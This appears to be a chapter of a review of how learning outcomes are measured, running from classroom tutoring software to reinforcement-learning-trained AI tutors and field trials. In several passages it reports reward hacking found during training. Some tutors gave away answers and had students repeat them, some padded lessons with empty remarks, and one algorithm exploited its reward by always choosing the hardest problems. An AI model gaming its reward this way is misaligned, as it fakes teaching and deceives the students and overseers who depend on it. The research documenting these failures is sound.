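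The main outcome was students' scores on a commercial algebra exam. Kulik and Fletcher report a first-year effect of −0.06 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. In the second year, high schools that used Cognitive Tutor scored about 0.20 SD higher. According to *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, by the Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the project, this would move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. Middle schools had a similar second-year effect, but it was not statistically significant. A later federal review, the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), lists neither year's high school result as significant, so the 0.20 SD gain is also uncertain.

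Israni and colleagues analyzed the software's logs from 4,460 students in 18 high schools and found that students used the software less in the second year. The median student spent 23.8 hours on it, down from 33.5, and worked on 228 problems, down from 309. Students were also much more likely to leave a section before meeting the software's criteria for mastery. Yet the program's effect on exam scores was larger that year. A company that tracked only hours, completed problems or mastered sections would have concluded that the program was getting worse.

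Mastery may still be useful. Teachers had a year's experience by then, and many schools had rearranged the curriculum to fit local requirements, either of which could have improved results. Comparing students within the trial, Israni and colleagues found that those whose teachers moved them on before mastery probably scored lower on the exam, although the effect varied widely between classrooms. The relationship between mastery and results therefore changed direction depending on whether one compared years or students.

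### Gaming the system

Students can also make more progress in the software than their knowledge warrants. In Cognitive Tutor, a student can get the answer by repeatedly asking for hints, and can often find it by repeatedly guessing. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) called the systematic use of these features to get correct answers and move ahead "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*.

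Researchers observed middle school students using tutoring software and compared their behavior with their post-test scores. Students who frequently gamed the software scored substantially lower than students who never did, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge. Other off-task behaviors, such as chatting or doing nothing, were much less strongly linked to poor learning. The study was observational, so some students may have gamed the software because they were already struggling.

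Gaming is a form of causal Goodhart, and a tutor trained to maximize completed steps would benefit from making it easier.

Baker and colleagues later tested a remedy for gaming in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006). They added a cartoon character called Scooter, which looked unhappy when a student gamed the system and gave extra exercises on the steps the student had skipped. Scooter reduced gaming by more than half. Students who received many extra exercises learned more, but Scooter had almost no effect on the others.

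### Better grades now and worse grades later

A test can follow the syllabus closely and still miss what students will need later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams, and students must take more advanced courses afterward whether or not they liked the first one. Carrell and West could therefore compare professors without the usual problem of stronger students choosing certain teachers or dropping the subject.

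Carrell and West used records of more than 10,000 students to estimate how much each professor raised grades in the current course and in later ones. In introductory calculus, students whose professor was one SD better at raising current grades scored about 0.05 SD higher. But students of the professors who did best on this measure did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Professors with less experience and lower academic rank tended to produce better results in the first course, while senior professors tended to produce better results in later ones.

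Perhaps less experienced professors kept closely to the material on the exam, while experienced professors taught the ideas behind it more broadly. The records contain grades, not recordings of lessons, so they can't confirm this. The reversal is still strong evidence because random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the professors' students explain it.

The later courses are like a delayed transfer test. A developer who ranked tutors by the exam at the end of the first course would favor tutors that left students less prepared for the next one. More scores from the same exam would make the ranking more precise but would not correct this mistake.

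Professors who raised students' grades in the current course received better student evaluations, but those evaluations poorly predicted performance in later courses, so they would not have corrected the problem either.

### When learning feels like failure

Students can misjudge a lesson even on the day they take it. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly divided introductory physics students at Harvard into two groups. In a class on one topic, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved problems, while the other group tried the same problems together before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for a class on another topic.

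After each class, students took a multiple-choice test and rated statements about, for example, how much they felt they had learned. Among the 149 students analyzed, test scores were 0.46 SD higher in the active classes, but the feeling of learning was 0.56 SD lower. If the researchers had used the ratings to choose a teaching method, they would have chosen the one that taught less.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this to effort. A fluent lecture makes the material seem easy, while students who struggle with a problem may take the struggle as a sign that they aren't learning. The same error would affect a chatbot trained on users' reports of growth.

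Students took the test immediately after each class, so the experiment does not show how much they remembered weeks later. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that instructors explain early in a course why active work can feel less productive. This may help students accept a better method, but a school would still need to test which method is better.

### Test scores that predicted adult outcomes

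*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* by Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) provides evidence against ignoring short-term test scores altogether, as the Air Force results might suggest developers should. The economists combined school and tax records for more than a million children from a large American school district. They estimated each teacher's value-added, which is how much better a teacher's students score than their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict. They then checked what happened to the students as adults.

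Students of teachers with high value-added, meaning a large estimated effect on test scores, were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. One school year with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher raised college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points and earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher from the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value.

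Schools did not assign these students to teachers at random, so high value-added teachers might have had students who would have done well anyway. Chetty and colleagues checked this by looking at scores when teachers moved between schools or grades. After a high value-added teacher arrived, scores rose by about as much as the estimates predicted. Jesse Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and argued in 2017 that these moves coincided with changes in the students' preparation, which would make the estimates less reliable. Chetty and colleagues rejected the criticism, and the size of the long-term effects remains in dispute.

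The effects on test scores faded to around a quarter of the original gain after about three years, although differences appeared again in adult outcomes. A delayed test would therefore have understated the benefit. The teachers may also have improved habits or attitudes that later tests did not measure.

The two studies are compatible because they examined different students, tests and kinds of teaching. Carrell and West compared college professors whose students took a common exam in one course, while Chetty and colleagues followed children taught by the same teacher for a year. Test scores can be a useful proxy for later outcomes in one setting and rank teachers in the wrong order in another, so a developer has to check whether scores predict those outcomes in each new use.

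Chetty and colleagues found the link between value-added scores and adult outcomes in a period when the scores did not decide teachers' pay or jobs. They warned that high stakes could lead teachers to teach to the test or cheat, which would weaken the link. Their study therefore did not test whether the scores would still predict adult outcomes if they were optimized, as a measure used to train an AI would be.

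### Score inflation and the audit test

Kentucky shows what can happen when a test score becomes a target. In the early 1990s, the state introduced a set of tests called KIRIS and judged schools by how much their results improved. Schools that exceeded their goals received money, and those that fell short could face sanctions. Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, compared the results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students across the United States and has no consequences for them or their schools.

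Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on KIRIS, the state test, but did not improve on NAEP. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains were roughly four times as large on KIRIS.

Score inflation is an increase in test scores that exceeds the improvement in what students know. It can happen without cheating because a test covers only a sample of a subject. If the algebra questions in a state exam always involve straight lines, teachers can spend more time on lines and less on other curves. Students then learn more about lines, but their higher scores exaggerate how much algebra they have learned. Teachers can also coach students on the wording or layout of typical questions, which helps even less outside the exam.

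Researchers can detect this with a second test that has no stakes, because nobody has much reason to prepare for it. They call it an audit test, and it is education's equivalent of the held-out measure. NAEP served that purpose in Kentucky.

The two tests in an audit may give different results because they emphasize different topics, as they did in the studies of tutoring software, or because students try harder when the results matter. These causes could explain part of the difference between KIRIS and NAEP, but they are less convincing as an explanation for all of it, because Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly around the same content as NAEP.

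*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed putting audit questions inside the high-stakes test. These questions would cover the same knowledge as the ordinary ones but avoid the predictable features that teachers could coach students on. The same students would answer both kinds on the same day, so differences in motivation would matter less. If scores rose much faster on the ordinary questions than on the audit questions over several years, the state would have evidence of score inflation. The state would have to keep replacing the audit questions, since teachers could learn to predict them as well.

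## Tutors trained on the learning gains of simulated students

Real students' exam results arrive too slowly to be used for training, so some researchers train tutors on the learning gains of simulated students, which are language models that play the student and take the tests. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in the test they use.

### Rewarding the next correct answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded a tutor for the student's next message. They used MathDial, a collection of math tutoring conversations with recruited people as the tutors and GPT-3.5 as the students. At each point in a conversation, the team collected four possible replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models. A prediction model estimated the probability that the student would answer correctly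 after each reply. GPT-4o also graded each reply overall from 1 to 10, using a rubric for accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the final answer.

The team rescaled the grade to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it with the predicted probability to score each reply. Two replies formed a training pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1. The team first trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then trained it on 9,662 pairs to favor the higher-scoring reply in each.

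The trained tutor's replies had an average predicted probability of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for the human tutors'. Its rubric grade was 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

One conversation shows where the improvement came from. In the math problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student had mistaken her revenue for her profit. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked for the total profit, which takes several more steps. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is. The predicted probability that the student would answer correctly was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's.

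Scarlatos and colleagues report that the tutor raised its score mainly by setting concrete tasks that students could manage more easily. Breaking up a problem is often good teaching, but causal Goodhart occurs when an easier question makes a correct answer more likely without teaching the student anything. The rubric limits this problem only as far as GPT-4o detects it.

The prediction model was also a weak substitute for a student. Given one correct and one incorrect response written by GPT-3.5, it rated the correct one as more likely to be right about 76% of the time. Two university students ranked tutor replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer, and on average they preferred the trained tutor's replies. But on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the students' agreement with each other was only 0.06, and their average agreement with the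 prediction model was 0.08.

### Rewarding a solved problem

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to the end of the conversation. In its method, later called TutorRL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the student and a 7-billion-parameter model played the tutor. The two models discussed a math problem that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. After up to 16 turns, the student tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation in its context.

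The reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if a language model judge found that the tutor had given away the answer or had not been helpful. The tutor held eight conversations about each problem, and the algorithm made the tutor's messages in the higher-scoring conversations more likely. Every message in a conversation received the same credit, so the algorithm could identify useful messages only by comparing many conversations.

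Under this reward, the size of the penalty λ determines whether the tutor learns to give hints or to state the solution. Suppose a student gets 90% of attempts right after the tutor states the solution and 50% right after the tutor only gives hints. With λ = 0.25, stating the solution earns 0.65 and hinting earns 0.50, so training favors stating the solution. Raising λ to 0.5 lowers the reward for stating the solution to 0.40, so training favors hints.

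| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training produced the largest rise in the solve rate and a tutor that nearly always gave away the solution. Tutors trained with a low penalty also used less obvious shortcuts, such as leaving the student only "2+3=?" to work out. Larger penalties generally reduced this behavior, but raising the penalty from 0.75 to 1.0 increased it, so a developer would have to find a good value by trial and error.

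A student who can read the solution can copy it, so part of the drop in solve rate at λ = 1.5 may be due to less copying. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the tutor taught less. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning better.

### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

EDUARDO, a training method released in October 2026 (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, *The Assistance Dilemma*), changes the test so that copying the answer should no longer help. The dilemma for tutors is that a student who gets too little help stays stuck, while one who gets too much learns little because the tutor has done the work. EDUARDO's simulated student is the same Llama model, and it stays frozen, meaning that its weights never change.

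In each lesson, the tutor teaches one problem and the student is tested on a variant of it. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants by changing the numbers or the story while keeping the solution method. The team kept a variant only if Gemini reached the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch, and if it was about as hard for the student as the original. This produced 8,671 pairs.

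Before the lesson, the student tries the variant 16 times without help, and the share of correct attempts is its pre-test score. The tutor and student then discuss the original problem for at most 22 turns. The tutor sees neither the variant nor an official solution to the original.

When the lesson ends, the program replaces every tutor message with the word "(hidden)" but leaves the student's own messages visible. The student then tries the variant another 16 times. If the tutor had just told the student that the answer was 53, the student could no longer see that message, and 53 would be wrong for the variant anyway.

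The reward starts from the normalized gain that Hake used to compare physics courses. Suppose the student solves the variant in 40% of attempts before the lesson and 55% after. The gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement. If the score instead fell to 30%, the reward would use the plain difference, −0.10.

One such result is very noisy. With 16 attempts at a true success rate of 55%, chance alone gives the post-test score a standard deviation of about 0.12. To offset this noise, each training step uses 16 lessons on each of 16 problems, and a typical run of 100 steps covers 25,600 lessons in 10 to 12 hours.

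EDUARDO then applies two pass-or-fail gates. A separate language model reads the conversation and votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. A tutor fails the correctness gate if it makes a mathematical mistake or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the handover gate if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution. Phrasing the key step as a question doesn't prevent a failure. If the tutor fails either gate, the reward becomes −0.2, whatever the student's gain. One version of TutorRL had already tried a similar rule, but with the old test.

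Finally, the program discounts positive gains when the tutor is long-winded. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the tutor's private reasoning before each message has a budget of 512. For a message of *t* tokens that exceeds its budget *T*, the discount factor is

1 / (1 + ((t − T) / T)²).

A message of 225 tokens gets a factor of 0.8, and one of 300 tokens gets 0.5. If every message in the example were 225 tokens long and the reasoning stayed within budget, the reward would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. Longer messages have more weight in the average, so a tutor cannot offset a long message with a few short ones.

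### The same gain from teaching and telling

In an ablation, Macina and colleagues trained the smallest, 4-billion-parameter version of the tutor several times, leaving out one part of the design each time. They tested every version on 494 new problems, always using a variant of the problem and hiding the tutor's messages. They also used a separate model of teaching quality to compare the tutors' replies with those of human tutors in MathDial.

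| Version | Simulated gain | Lessons in which the tutor handed over the solution | Replies rated above the human tutor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13%, unreliable | 65% |

The simulated gains are too close to tell apart, since each has a margin of error of about 0.04. But without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often.

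In the version in the last row, 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty because the tutor had reached its limit on private reasoning. An empty message cannot contain a handover, so the 13% does not show that hiding the tutor's words makes handovers more common.

The test did not separate teaching from telling because it hid the tutor's words but not the student's. If the tutor explains how to factor 85,085 and the student writes down the steps, the student can still see them during the test. The variant needs the same method, so the student can follow those steps with new numbers.

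The design hides the tutor's words because a person can remember a method differently after working it out than after copying it. A frozen model has no memory outside the conversation, so the same written steps help it equally whether it worked them out or copied them. Macina and colleagues found that its gain levels off at around 0.24 in both cases.

Untrained tutors show the same pattern. Qwen3-14B, an open model, gave away the solution in 98% of lessons and produced a gain of 0.19, although about a quarter of its lessons hit a length limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of lessons and produced a gain of 0.21. Even generally weak tutors produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the student's own attempts during the lesson.

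In Meta's experiment with love reactions, the reward rose while helpfulness fell. Here the reward hardly changed while the quality of teaching varied, so training did not discourage a habit that left the reward intact. The gates did discourage it, but they are a rule about the tutor's behavior and don't measure anything about the student. What counts as good teaching therefore now depends partly on the judge, and not only on the test.

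That decision can make a large difference. The TutorRL study found that the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away the solution in 29% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model. The studies used different judges and lessons, but a stricter definition of giving away the solution probably explains much of the gap.

During development, the team also saw reward hacking. Some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it appeared in the student's own messages. Others filled the lesson with empty remarks and were rewarded for the gain the student would have made alone. The team checked for this by reading conversations and having an independent judge estimate how much of the work the student did. The correctness gate also fails tutors that ask students to repeat what they have just heard.

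### Asking for reasons and never letting go

To see what training had changed, Macina and colleagues compared their largest tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, with the same model before training. They used TutorMoments, a benchmark that continues real tutoring sessions from chosen moments. A different language model played the student, and another sorted the tutor's messages into 13 kinds of move.

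After training, requests for justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions from 23.2% to 41.4%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%. In one lesson, the student had to decide which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The untrained model told the student which one was, and explained that it increased by 2 each time. The trained tutor asked how the two sequences differed, and the student gave the explanation.

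The handover gate accounts for the drop in explanations and answers. But the reward has no term for justification, and Macina and colleagues see its rise as an emergent result of training. This is plausible because the tutor's words are hidden in the test, while a student who has explained a step can still use that written explanation. However, during training the tutor was instructed to let students make the decisions and told that students remember best what they put into their own words. These instructions may have prompted the behavior that the reward then strengthened.

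Training also removed support fading, in which a good tutor gradually withdraws help until the student can work alone. After training, 0% of the tutor's moves set independent work. Support fading helps students over several problems, but each EDUARDO lesson covers only one, with the test immediately afterwards. Within that lesson, a tutor is rewarded more for asking another question than for letting the student work alone.

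The loss of fading support directly affects user growth, but a tutor that never reduces its help may still produce a good score at the end of each lesson. A reward that covered ten problems, with the student solving the last few alone, might lead the tutor to reduce its help over time again. This would also require a simulated student that, like a person, keeps some of what it learns from one problem to the next and forgets some of it.

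Encouragement stayed rare, rising from 1.7% to 2.0% of moves. The simulated student has no feelings that could affect its score, so the reward gave the tutor no incentive to encourage it.

### Results outside the training setup

The learning gain of simulated students taught by the largest tutor rose from 0.22 to 0.29 after the tutor was trained. Macina and colleagues consider this weak evidence of better teaching and rely on outside benchmarks instead, because bad tutors also score fairly well on simulated gain.

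In 500 MathDial conversations, the separate model of teaching quality rated the trained tutor's reply above the human tutor's 89% of the time, compared with 82% before training and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In conversations from Eedi, a learning platform where students chat with human tutors, the rate fell slightly, from 84% before training to 82% after. The smaller tutors with 4 and 9 billion parameters improved a lot on both sets of conversations, while the one with 14 billion changed little.

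On MathTutorBench, which tests several tutoring skills, the largest tutor scored 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.80. On TutorMoments, the largest tutor scored highest for giving suitable support and avoiding excessive help, and second to Claude Opus 4.8 for pressing students to reason carefully. It also used less than half as much private reasoning as any model it was compared with on that benchmark. When the instructions stated what the benchmark rewarded, the leading commercial models overtook it on pressing for careful reasoning and avoiding excessive help, so they could evidently tutor well but didn't do so unless asked.

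These results make it less likely that the tutor only learned to score well with one judge. However, they are scores that language models gave to the tutor's messages, so they don't show that anyone learned. None of the three tutors in this line of work has taught real students in a published test, although another team has tried reinforcement learning with students in a high school.

Macina and colleagues name further limits. They trained the tutor with a single frozen student, so it may have adapted to that model's particular mistakes. They tested only mathematics problems very similar to the ones taught. The ablation used one model size and trained each version only once, so some of the difference between 31% and 47% could be chance variation between runs.

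### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Fourteen used simulated students. Only 10 measured what people learned, and just one of those 10 tested transfer or delayed memory. The review recommends checking whether a simulated student makes realistic mistakes, whether its ability matches that of the student it represents, and whether it responds to changes in tutoring as a real student would. The last check matters most for training, because the algorithm learns entirely from differences between tutors' actions.

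Even realistic mistakes are hard to simulate. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models predict each student's next message in real conversations between middle school students and tutors on Eedi. GPT-4.1, prompted to act like a student with instructions adapted from TutorRL, reproduced only 2.2% of the real students' errors. Smaller models trained on real conversations reproduced 5% to 8%. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 19% even when given a summary of how the student had behaved in that same conversation.

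No simulator could score 100%, because the same student might make a different mistake on another day. But the instructed models also differed from students in more basic ways, being right too often and writing too much. One version averaged about 11 words per message, while real students averaged four. The trained models matched students' style and actions more closely, but their messages were too short, at about two words, and varied little from one simulated student to another.

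*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested how simulated students respond to feedback. For example, a student might think that 82 − 25 is 63 because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A tutor could explain borrowing, correct a mistake the student hasn't made, or just say that the answer is wrong. If the student really holds the misconception, explaining borrowing should help far more than the other two replies.

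Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which simulates the student in both TutorRL and EDUARDO, corrected its answers to arithmetic problems 73% of the time after feedback on its actual mistake, 68% after feedback on the wrong mistake, and 59% when told only that its answer was wrong. The "selective flip score" used by Do and colleagues is the first figure minus the average of the other two, or about 0.09 here. A student that always corrected itself after the right feedback and never otherwise would score 1.

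More capable models were even less selective. GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself at least 93% of the time after any of the three kinds of feedback. These models can already solve the problem, so any hint that something is wrong leads them to work it out again. A tutor trained on such a student would receive almost as much reward for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one.

EDUARDO partly avoids this problem. Its student isn't told to pretend to be confused, so its mistakes are real. It solves the training problems less than 30% of the time on average, so it often can't correct its mistakes by trying again. These mistakes may still differ from the ones children make. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models (2026)* warns that a language model's errors can be superficial departures from expert reasoning, without a stable misconception behind them. A tutor that becomes good at finding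 superficial errors may be no better at finding errors that come from a stable misconception.

To simulate students, Do and colleagues trained models on examples in which the student changes its answer only after relevant feedback. This raised Llama's selective flip score by 0.447 on arithmetic, but by only 0.090 on multiple-choice questions from Eedi, which involve finer distinctions between misconceptions. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples to fit the researchers' idea of a consistent student. Real students sometimes give in to a teacher who has misunderstood them, and the study did not measure how often.

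### Simulators built from students' records

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the simulators in *StudentSim* by training a model on records from many real learners, then making a copy for each of 60 individuals and training it on that person's chess moves, English essays or math answers. They scored each simulator on fidelity, meaning how well it reproduced what the person did, and on responsiveness, meaning how often it reached the right answer after a tutor's guidance.

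| Simulator | Fidelity in chess | Responsiveness in chess | Fidelity in math | Responsiveness in math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4, told to act as the student | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The fidelity scores are based on what people actually did, but the responsiveness scores in chess and math are not, because a language model wrote the guidance and the records don't show how the real player or student would have reacted to it. A simulator that always understood the tutor at once would get a perfect responsiveness score. If it also corrected itself after irrelevant advice, Do and colleagues would count it as a failure, but Yang and colleagues did not test for this.

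Yang and colleagues also used a StudentSim model to train a chess tutor. The tutor received a higher reward when its advice led the simulated player to a better move, as judged by a chess engine. Eight competitive players rated advice from different versions of the tutor without knowing which version had written it. They found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of replies from the tutor trained with StudentSim, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They also gave the StudentSim-trained tutor the highest ratings for guidance and for how well its advice suited the student.

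In the comparison with GPT-5.4, the rewards differed in more than the simulator. The StudentSim reward included two checks that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, one for descriptions that didn't match the board and one for teaching style. Since the first check penalizes factual errors, it could explain much of the gain in accuracy. The raters judged how good the advice was, but nobody measured whether players who read it made better moves in later games.

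## Field trials that test students without the AI

User growth shows in what a person can do without AI, but ordinary school records measure this poorly. In a pilot analysis in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored substantially higher on assignments they could do with AI than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap could not be attributed to AI. A trial avoids this problem if it assigns AI help at random and then gives everyone the same test without AI.

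### The Taipei trial

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with such a test. They ran a Python programming course in ten Taipei high schools over about five months in 2025. Students watched recorded lectures and solved practice problems on a website with a built-in chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot explained ideas and error messages and was instructed not to give direct answers.

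The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two ways of ordering the practice problems. The control group got a fixed sequence from easy to hard within each of the ten modules. In the treatment group, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem but did not change how the chatbot talked. Both groups had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, and usually had to solve 15 problems per module. The trial therefore tested the choice of problems and could not show whether having a chatbot helps.

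### What the algorithm optimized

The algorithm needed an estimate of each student's mastery. Students had to keep working on a problem until they solved it, so eventual success was a poor measure. Chung and colleagues instead had a language model count serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fixed a typo or changed the formatting. They treated fewer attempts as a sign of greater mastery, after adjusting for the problem's difficulty.

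The algorithm assumed that the effort a student needs, measured in attempts on a standard problem, falls toward a personal floor with practice:

new effort = floor + (old effort − floor) × e^(−*s*(1.2 + *d*)).

Here *s* is the student's learning speed and *d* is the problem's difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). Suppose a student needs five attempts at first, has a floor of one and learns at a speed of 0.3. One easy problem lowers the expected effort to 3.8 attempts, and a second lowers it to 2.9.

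Chung and colleagues gave reward for setting problems of suitable difficulty and none for mastery itself. Under their rule, the right problem was easy while more than 60% of the student's initial gap remained, medium at 60% or less, hard at 40% or less, and very hard at 20% or less. A matching choice earned one point, and each level of mismatch lost a quarter of a point. The student in the example has 49% of the gap left after two easy problems, so the third should be medium. A student with the same starting point and a learning speed of 0.1 should get five easy problems first. The rule is based on the idea that students stay engaged and learn more when problems are challenging but within reach.

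Nobody can observe a student's learning speed directly, so the algorithm started with many possible student profiles drawn from earlier data and gave more weight to those that best predicted the student's attempts. For each possible next difficulty, it simulated ten problems ahead, then chose the difficulty with the highest expected reward.

In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning method gamed this reward by learning to choose the hardest problems every time. The formula suggests this happened because harder problems always speed up learning in the model, so a few very hard ones soon make "very hard" the right level. Under the matching rule alone, always choosing very hard problems would earn 14 of 15 possible points over 15 problems with the student in the example. The simulated student couldn't give up, as a real beginner might. The team corrected the reinforcement learning method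 with a larger penalty for hard problems at the start, but used the planning algorithm in the schools.

### What the exam showed

Students took a two-hour handwritten exam at school with no digital devices. They wrote programs and predicted what other short programs would print. Outside graders marked the papers. The algorithm never used the exam scores, so the exam was a held-out measure. The exam was written from the course materials, and Kulik and Fletcher found that such local tests tend to show larger effects. But both groups had taken the same course, so the exam's close fit to the material did not obviously favor either one.

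The treatment group scored 0.15 SD higher after adjustment for students' backgrounds, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. In raw marks, the control group averaged about 32 out of 100, and the treatment group scored 3.6 points more. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. They acknowledge that such figures may differ between subjects, so the conversion is a rough guide to how much Python students learned.

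The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. As planned in advance, the researchers excluded 94 who did not take the exam and 29 flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 students in their final year, whose shortened course was about half over before the algorithm started working. Exclusion rates were almost equal in the two groups, at 26.2% and 26.7%, which makes it less likely that dropout produced the result. Excluding the final-year students is reasonable because they got only part of the treatment, but when they are included, the estimated effect falls to about 0.12 SD and is no longer statistically significant.

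Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with some Python skill gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). This may be because a fixed sequence suits students who already know the basics but moves too fast or too slowly for many beginners. The difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), so the evidence that beginners benefited is stronger than the evidence that experienced students did not.

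### Why more time may have helped

Students in both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the treatment group spent more time and made more attempts. To estimate how much this mattered, Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that does not. They estimated how much the algorithm increased students' time on the website and how strongly time correlated with exam scores among otherwise similar students. These estimates implied an effect through time of about 0.19 SD and a direct effect close to zero. The same calculation with attempts gave an effect of about 0.15 SD, again with a direct effect close to zero.

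The extra time may not have caused the higher scores. The researchers randomized the order of the problems, but students decided how long to work. A motivated student may work longer and also score higher for other reasons, such as studying at home. The researchers calculated that a correlation of about 0.3 between the unmeasured influences on engagement and those on scores would reduce the estimated effect through engagement to zero.

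The treatment group may also have spent extra time because its problems were harder on average. Chung and colleagues argue against this using their pilot study, in which some students got problems of random difficulty. Average difficulty was not significantly related to exam scores in the pilot, but the analysis included only 28 students, too few to rule out a useful effect.

The number of attempts a student makes is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either difficulty or persistence. The algorithm treated many serious attempts at a problem as a sign of low skill, yet students who made more attempts over the whole course tended to score higher on the exam.

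Engagement was the goal of Meta's social chatbot, and nobody checked whether users gained anything else from it. In Taipei, students had to solve each problem before moving on, the website blocked copying and pasting, and the chatbot withheld answers, so they probably spent much of their extra time programming. If the algorithm had been rewarded for time, it could have raised the reward by choosing problems that were slow to solve and taught little. The RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor is another reason to be cautious about rewarding time, because students spent fewer hours with the software in the year when it had the larger effect on exam scores.

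### Better practice and worse tests

Other trials compared people who had AI help with people who had none. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers reviewed a topic, then students practiced it in a 90-minute session and took a test. The researchers repeated this for four topics and randomly assigned whole classrooms to practice with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor or without AI. GPT Base resembled ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

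KQED reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, then scored 17% lower on the test. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did no better on the test than the group without AI. A developer who judged the tutors by practice scores would have ranked both above practice without AI, even though neither raised test scores.

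Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Base also made mistakes, and PsyPost says students copied them without understanding the material. The researchers found that how much students thought they had learned did not match how they performed, so students' own judgments did not reliably reveal the problem.

These results are compatible with those from Taipei. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but did not make students better than they would have been without AI. In Taipei, both groups had a chatbot with similar safeguards, and the gain came from a better choice of problems.

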